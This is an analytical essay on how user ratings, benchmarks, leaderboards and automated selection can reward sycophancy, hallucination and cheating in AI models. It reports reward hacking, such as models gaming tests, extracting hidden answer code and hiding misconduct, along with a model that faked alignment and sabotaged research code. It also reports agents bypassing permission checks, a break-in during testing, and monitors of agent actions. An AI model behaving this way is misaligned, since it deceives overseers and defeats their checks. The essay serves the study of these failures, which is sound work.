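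Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect models that behave differently when tested. They told models that they were taking a test and should be as cautious as possible, in some versions only on certain questions. A model that is cautious only on some questions gives an unusual pattern of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. A statistical check detected at least 80% of these cases, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. A model that is more cautious on every question doesn't produce this pattern, so an auditor would need to compare its results with earlier ones. The models in the study were following simple instructions, and one that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to detect.

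### What would settle the disagreement

Optimists would be right on this point if controlled tests of many practices adopted for performance showed that most of them reduced harm, including harm that nobody had trained against. Models would have to be unable to tell the tests from ordinary use. Practices that raised capability more should also reduce harm more.

If the pessimists are right, the same tests should show harm rising, and rising more when capability gains are larger. A new model that is safer than its predecessor does not refute them if the improvement came from extra safety work, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. Their view would be hard to defend if harm also fell when developers left that work out.

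If harm fell only where developers tested for it, that would support the view that selection follows whatever developers measure. Outside researchers could check this by writing tests for a wide range of harms and giving developers a random half of them. After developers had chosen training recipes over several rounds, the researchers would compare progress on the harms covered by the shared tests with progress on the rest.

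## What user ratings reward

Users cannot rate a model lower for a harm they do not notice. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The update did well in a live test with users, but OpenAI withdrew it within a week of launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI usually prepared such updates by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them. This time it wanted to make better use of user feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of users' earlier conversations. One change turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into an additional reward in reinforcement learning.

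OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and memory sometimes makes flattery worse. The company called this an early assessment and did not give the size of each reward, so outsiders cannot check its explanation.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose that under the old rewards a flattering answer scored 4 points lower than an equally useful plain one, and that each of three changes shifts the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 2.5 points lower. With all three, it scores half a point higher, so training begins to encourage flattery. A team that tests the changes one at a time, as is usual in ablations, would miss this reversal.

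The model generally appeared to do well in the tests OpenAI ran without users, including tests of its behaviour. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process had no test for sycophancy.

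OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

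Two things had gone wrong. The ratings could not reveal sycophancy, because a click records only whether someone liked an answer, and no other launch test covered it. The people who decided on the launch also gave more weight to the numbers than to a warning from their own testers. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often testers find a model slightly off, or how often they turn out to be right, and a company that held back every such model might seldom launch one.

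OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. A few days later, it said it would also test for sycophancy before launches, invite volunteers to try some models early, and take hands-on testing more seriously. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when live tests looked good.

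### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Training can produce a lot of flattery even if raters like it only slightly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence from Sharma and colleagues that people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful.

Suppose raters compare two equally good answers, one of which flatters the user, and pick the flattering one 55% of the time. A reward model usually turns such choices into scores with the formula

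P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where P is the chance that a rater prefers the flattering answer and d is how much higher its reward is. If P is 55%, d is about 0.2. The reward model has made no error here, since it has learned what raters like.

Training then adjusts the language model to maximise r − βD, the reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If D has its usual form and training reaches the best possible balance, the odds of a flattering answer are multiplied by e^(d/β). With β at 0.1, that is about 7.4, so a model that flattered in half its answers now does so in 88% of them. With β at 0.05, the figure is 98%, even though the raters preferred flattery only slightly.

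Real training includes other rewards and usually stops before this point, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The same arithmetic amplifies good preferences. If raters can spot invented facts and slightly prefer answers without them, training can make invented facts less common, as it did with InstructGPT.

### How people rate a flatterer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how people rate flattering advice and how it affects them. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but 11 AI models told, on average, 51% of them that they were not.

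In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version treated the person's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. Those who used the flattering version rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. People described the flattering version as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

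However, the experiment compared two extremes. Cheng and colleagues told the critical version to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever had happened. Some people may have rated it lower because it was unfair to them, so the experiment does not show that people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. It also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which flattery again made people less willing to make amends.

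Naveed and Fain gave about 400 people each one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, to discuss political questions or get feedback on emails they had written. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to flatter, either gently or strongly. In a separate test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers. The version told to prioritize accuracy still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the one with no special instructions and 8.7% for the one told to flatter strongly.

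People nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. A developer who relied on these ratings would reject the most accurate version, but would have no reason to prefer the ordinary one to a flattering version that almost always gave in. Each study had only about 50 people using each version, so it could have missed modest differences.

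When people can try several assistants, many choose the one that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If OpenAI lets users choose a personality, some may choose the flattery that OpenAI removed.

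Flattery does not always do measurable harm. In Naveed and Fain's study, the final emails were about equally good with every version, and people changed their political opinions about equally often. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with an ordinary chatbot made people's choices less polarised, even though the chatbot was sycophantic on average. The harm seems to depend on the task, and may be especially bad in quarrels, where the user tells only one side.

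### Training a model to win an audience

In those experiments, researchers told the models to flatter. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead rewarded models for success with an audience and checked whether they became less honest. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronic goods, campaigning for political candidates and posting about news stories.

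For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different biographies, who each said what they thought of the messages and picked one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought. The trained model then competed against its original version on new products, candidates and stories, and GPT-4o checked each message for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the second method.

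| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case, although the product description never mentioned silicone. In a post about a bombing, the model raised the reported number of deaths from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

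The paper's summary makes these results look more dramatic than they are. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, but leaves out the fall for Llama. For sales and elections, it pairs a gain in success from one training run with a rise in harm from another.

Deception cannot explain most of Llama's extra wins, either. Llama won about 56% of its sales contests, but its share of misleading pitches rose by only about a third of a percentage point. The deception looks more like hitchhiking, in which an unwanted trait spreads alongside the traits people like. In El and Zou's task, the audience saw only the messages, so it could not tell an invented silicone case from a real one.

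When El and Zou repeated the work with a simulated audience described only by traits such as age, education and income, the models again learned to win. On average, misleading sales pitches still increased by 18%, but election disinformation did not change. Simulated audiences may also prefer messages written in their own style, and unlike real customers, they can't look things up, return a product or warn others. In one check with real people, the trained Llama's product descriptions won 520 of 925 comparisons with the original model's. This confirmed that the model had become more persuasive to people, but not that people would have rewarded its false claims once they knew about them.

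### Picking the best of many variants

A developer can also select for what raters like without further training, by making many versions of a model and keeping the one that people rate highest. Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMArena, makes this easy. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

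In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased models on the site and published a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, they counted ten private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

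Picking the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even if the variants are identical, because each score depends partly on luck, such as which visitors happened to vote. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two identical copies will score on average about 6 points above the model's true level, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

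LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, but a developer that publishes only its best result still benefits from that error. LMArena put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. It also objected that the much larger gains in the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. The paper is also inconsistent about those gains, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

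LMArena said any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Simon Willison, a technology blogger, thought the site's first responses avoided the main problem, which was that companies could hide their worse scores. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) still allows private testing of several variants, but marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

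Retesting the top-scoring variant with new votes corrects for luck, but not for voters' tastes. Suppose ten variants differ in true appeal with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck shifts their scores with the same standard deviation. On average, the top scorer will lead the average variant by about 22 points. About half of that lead will disappear with new votes. The other half reflects what voters prefer, but they may prefer the variant partly because it flatters them.

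If flattery and score have a correlation of 0.3 across variants, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will on average be 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than a typical one. This can happen without anyone intending it, and repeating the vote with similar visitors would only confirm the choice.

Companies can also train on what the site's visitors ask and prefer. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, making Arena data 70% of a model's fine-tuning material raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a model, rather than people, judges the answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about human votes, but it shows how a model can improve on one kind of test without improving much in general.

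### Which faults users notice

Optimists can point out that the GPT-4o fault lasted only a few days. Once about 500 million weekly users had access to the update, OpenAI discovered the fault its tests had missed, withdrew the model and changed its launch process. Boudry and Friederich expect this sort of correction when a product behaves badly in public.

The fault was unusually easy to notice because the change was sudden, affected ordinary conversations and was often obvious from a single answer. People can recognise flattery when there is a lot of it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, though they had been asked to judge that trait.

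Milder flattery is easier to miss. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on a technical problem with chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were. Most did not notice that sycophancy affected the answers. One novice who did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted a mistaken theory.

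Some people notice flattery and do not mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how users discuss ChatGPT, found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of discussions, such as concern that it could validate harmful thoughts. Other users valued the model's support, some as a kind of therapy.

The withdrawal also removed only the sudden increase in flattery. The critical commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* cites press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and says that this began before the April update. These anecdotes do not show how common the problem was, but Cheng and colleagues used flattering answers from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o in one of their experiments, and the ordinary assistant that Naveed and Fain tested in 2026 still gave up many correct answers under pressure.

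Rare harms are hard to find in a live test even when they are severe. If a model seriously misleads one user in 100,000 each week, a week-long trial with 10,000 people will probably include no cases. With 500 million users, there would be about 5,000 cases a week. Those people might be unable to recognise the harm, and their clicks would hardly change the average.

Other harms fall on people who never rate the answer, such as a friend who is owed an apology that a chatbot persuades the user not to make. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could help with advice that users come to regret, but it would not account for harm to the friend. It could even favour flattery if the company judges satisfaction by whether people come back, since the people in the quarrel experiment were more willing to return to the version that took their side.

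## What automatic tests reward

Flattery does not raise a model's score when a program compares its answers with an answer key, so automatic scoring avoids one weakness of user ratings. It is also much cheaper than paying people to judge. But a program checks only what it was written to check, and the easiest way to get a high score may be a habit nobody wanted, such as guessing.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

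Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". If the test also subtracts a point for a wrong answer, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the model does better by answering "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests of the first kind help explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

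They trace such falsehoods back to pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can know a birthday only if it has read it somewhere. Under simplified assumptions, the share of such facts that a base model gets wrong will be at least as large as the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. The reasoning builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to judge how much the sample had missed. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

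Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but accuracy scores discourage this. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The one that says it doesn't know the other 40 answers scores 60. The one that guesses scores 72 on average and makes 28 false statements. A developer who compares recipes by accuracy will keep the recipe that produced the guesser. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would average only 44.

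Reinforcement learning can build the same preference into a model directly. Suppose a model being trained with GRPO answers a hard question eight times. It says "I don't know" four times and guesses four times, and one guess is right. The table gives the advantage of each answer, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it.

| Answer | Wrong answers cost nothing | Wrong answers cost 1 point |
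|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Wrong guess | −0.38 | −1.13 |

Without a penalty, training discourages an admission of ignorance exactly as much as a false answer. With the penalty, it encourages the admission.

Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring rules of ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades each answer from 1 to 10, and under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

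Researchers have written tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few of these can outweigh all the other tests. They contrast hallucination with a model's habit of beginning too many answers with "Certainly". One test is enough to fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores elsewhere, but a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every other benchmark.

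### A stated penalty for errors

Their proposal is to write a confidence threshold, t, into the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p)t / (1 − t)

The expected score for an answer is above zero only when p, the probability that it is correct, is greater than the confidence threshold t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when the threshold is 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. A threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring.

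Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that the best-known benchmarks should adopt this practice because developers already compete on them. No single penalty suits every use, because a false statement about how many people a lift can carry does more damage than a wrong guess at an acronym. If the question states the penalty, a good model can guess when the penalty is low and decline to answer when it is high.

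In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested how the scoring affects the appeal of a remedy for hallucinations. They gave 4,326 factual questions to models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The remedy has the model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagree. All four models made fewer errors this way. But some of the answers they withheld had been correct, so they also gave fewer right answers, and anyone choosing by accuracy would reject the remedy.

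OpenAI's models show the same conflict. On these questions, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model. They point out that developers use scores to choose data, network designs and training algorithms as well as finished models, so a bias towards guessing can affect every stage of development.

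Some researchers think better scoring can reduce hallucination only to a limited extent. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a list of known answers and a calculator could avoid it by answering "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between a model and the truth as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues do not count an admission of ignorance as an error.

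Another objection is that benchmarks are only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who compare answers often prefer the confident one, and that reward models learn this preference. If so, RLHF could still train a model to bluff even if its developer corrected every benchmark.

The evidence that scoring causes hallucination is also mostly indirect. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers, described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The later experiment changed the instructions given to finished models but trained none under the new rule. It shows that accuracy scores penalise one remedy, but it does not measure how much less a model would hallucinate if its developer had trained and chosen it differently.

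Developers do not choose by accuracy alone. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though an older model narrowly beat it on accuracy, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models. This fits the optimists' view, since false answers annoy customers and a company therefore has some reason to accept a slightly lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer false answers.

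In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks still marked each answer as either right or wrong. They mentioned one newer measure, the "net score", which subtracts a point for each error.

### Reward hacking

A model that guesses is still following the rules of the test. Reward hacking goes further, because the model gets the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might get full marks by writing code that produces the output the tests check for, without fixing the fault.

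Reinforcement learning can make a rare form of cheating common. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem honestly but cheats its way past the tests once in 64 attempts. Under GRPO, that one attempt gets an advantage of about 7.9, whereas each right answer on a problem the model solves honestly half the time gets an advantage of only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on the hardest problems, where honest attempts fail and developers most want to see progress.

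A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways, according to a study Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers took a pretrained model, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful goals, and sometimes tried to sabotage the research code it was working on.

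After ordinary safety training, which used RLHF on typical chat requests, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

Anthropic found three remedies that worked: preventing the model from cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. A model told this still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the other misbehaviour. This may be because rewarding a model for breaking rules teaches it to break rules generally, and cheating with permission doesn't break a rule.

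The study shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because Anthropic supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose the tasks. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, similarly claims only that reward hacking has led to wider misbehaviour by agents in the settings researchers have studied.

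Even so, the result matters for the choice of training practices, because sabotage could spread by hitchhiking on the higher scores that cheating brings.

### Three results for one model

Cheating also makes it hard to establish how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A time horizon of two hours means a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

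METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment and sometimes used methods the task forbade. In one attempt, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
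|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at very long tasks, solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks would be longer than the model's horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second and shorter than it under the third.

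Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval for that estimate is so wide. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of Sol's ability.

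Sol's place among its rivals also depends on how cheating is counted. At 11.3 hours it is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer points out, but counting cheating as success puts it beyond the range that the test can measure reliably. A developer comparing two training recipes could likewise get opposite results. A recipe that makes its model cheat more may have the better raw score but fall behind once someone has read the attempts and marked the cheating as failure. A team that never looks for cheating is in effect counting it as success.

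METR found some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to hide misconduct, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This makes the good results for Sol's successor, Astra, harder to interpret.

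METR's independence was limited because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

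### Faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks

A model can behave honestly and still get the wrong score because the test is faulty. SWE-bench, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, gives a model the code from a public software project and a description of a real bug in it, then runs tests the model has not seen. The model passes only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it soon became standard in announcements of new models.

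Eighteen months later, OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too strict. For example, one test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, as when a description covered one fault and its tests covered three.

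These faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. A model using only the problem descriptions would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The differences between leading models had come to depend on a small number of problems, many of them faulty.

Models could still pass some of the faulty problems if they had seen the answers in training, since the projects are public and developers train on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting from the software's release notes that the tests required but the description did not mention.

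A developer who chose training data by this benchmark could therefore prefer data that contained the answers. The team would believe it had found a better way to teach programming, and others might copy its data for the same reason, although training on the answers would not make the model dangerous.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, classed 27.4% as broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum writer who audited the whole set found that 15% to 24% of the tasks could not be solved as written. The writer had reported the faults to the benchmark's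 maintainers and received no reply.

If the engineers were right, only about 66% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed a good number of broken ones. For 9.4% of all the tasks, the most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete repair could pass them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying repairs from the projects' own records of past changes instead of working them out.

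Tests that are too strict reject good work and give an advantage to a model that remembers the original repair, while tests that are too weak accept unfinished work. If a developer also used weak tests as rewards in reinforcement learning, its model would learn to do the minimum needed to pass and could then report the unfinished job as complete.

The audits also give optimists some support, since OpenAI, a leading developer, looked for the faults, published them and gave up a benchmark on which its models scored well. But the correction was slow, coming after the industry had relied on SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half. OpenAI notes that it uses the results of such evaluations in its own safety decisions.

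### When AI agents choose the changes

A person choosing between two training recipes can look beyond the score and notice, for example, that a fix is suspiciously short. As AI agents make more of these choices, a fixed score replaces part of that judgement.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based the figures on its internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic was rating its own work, and the figures do not show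 how often Claude decided which training change to keep.

If an agent with that job were told to improve a model's coding, it could write several hundred versions of the reward, train a small model with each, and keep the version whose model scored highest on a benchmark. Gong and colleagues describe such systems as repeated rounds in which one part proposes changes, an evaluator scores them, and the winners become the starting point for the next round. Selection works here much as it does among human developers, but a round can take hours instead of a year.

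In one example, two coding agents discover the same way around a permission check. The first uses it once and keeps no record, so the failure ends with that task. The second gets a high score, saves the trick as a reusable skill and applies it to later tasks. If developers then train a new model on records of that work, the new model may learn the trick too, even though it never faced the original problem.

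In the earlier formula for selection, k stood for how strongly developers avoid harmful recipes. An agent that chooses which changes to keep based only on a score does nothing to avoid harms the score doesn't measure, so its k for those harms is zero.

Agents can also search far more widely than people, which gives them more chances to find a fault in the test. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes to a recipe. Ten improve the model's coding, five teach it to exploit weak tests, and 20 appear to help through luck. Repeating the tests removes most of the lucky ones. The five that teach exploits score just as well the second time, so they make up about a third of what remains. Finding them would require reading the code or using a different test.

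Gong and colleagues warn that the problem can get worse if the evaluator also changes. An evaluator revised using answers it has already approved may approve more answers with the same faults. But a fixed evaluator that misses certain faults also gives biased results in every round. Their survey draws mostly on experiments with single changes, which they acknowledge do not prove that harm builds up over many rounds.

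They suggest putting security checks into the selection itself, so that the system rejects a change that bypasses permissions, however well it scores. Developers can also give an agent a safety score to improve. Either approach would restore some of the missing pressure against harm, but only for harms that someone has found a way to test for.

Human judgement is also fallible, since OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts when it launched the update that made GPT-4o more flattering. Agents may even help to repair tests. When OpenAI used agents to inspect SWE-Bench Pro, it found that better models make faulty tasks easier to detect. But the agent review identified weak tests as the problem in only 4.1% of tasks, while engineers did so in 9.4%. Weak tests let unfinished work pass, so they are the most important faults to catch when the choice is automated.

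People can supply the missing judgement only for work they have time to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before an agent carries it out, and Raj reports that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of them. Such monitoring can catch an agent that tries to do something forbidden, but it is less likely to catch a small, authorised change to a reward that raises the coding score and teaches the next model to skip its tests.

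## Harms that no developer's score counts

When an agent learns to exploit weak tests, its developer ends up with a worse product and has some reason to look for the cause. Other harms fall on people who neither build nor use the model. Leaderboards don't measure the harm to an author whose book a company copied without paying, or to a household that pays more for electricity because of a nearby data centre.

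Economists call this kind of harm an external cost. Suppose a new training practice earns a developer $10 million and costs outsiders $30 million. The developer profits, so it will adopt the practice, even though society is $20 million worse off, leaving aside any benefit to customers. As rivals copy the practice, the harm grows, and the developer's gain shrinks if most of it came from customers who switched from those rivals. Once ten developers use the practice, none of them is ahead, and outsiders lose $300 million if each developer does the same damage.

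Developers pay for some of the damage they cause through electricity bills, court-awarded damages and regulatory fines. In the example, the developer would drop the practice if it expected to pay for more than a third of the harm. Full compensation in court for proven harm might still not deter it. If victims could prove only a fifth of the harm, the developer would expect to pay $6 million and would still profit from the practice.

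### LAION-5B

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, and it needs hundreds of millions of them. Companies had kept their collections private, but LAION, a non-profit research group, built a public one. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how. The group extracted images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with the short descriptions that pages supply for people who cannot see the pictures. An OpenAI model called CLIP then scored how well each description matched its image. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion, which LAION published as a list of links and captions.

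Schuhmann and colleagues checked that such data was good enough by training image-recognition models on 400 million of the pairs. The models matched or came close to OpenAI's own on standard tests. Stability AI, which helped to fund the dataset, used parts of it to train the popular image generator Stable Diffusion, and other developers trained on it or on its smaller predecessor. Schuhmann and colleagues had strongly recommended using it only for academic research. They had tried to filter out illegal images, but they only labelled other offensive ones and left users to decide whether to exclude them.

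In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He searched mainly by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, so the researchers never had to look at the images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, as 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that the dataset contained such material as early as 2021.

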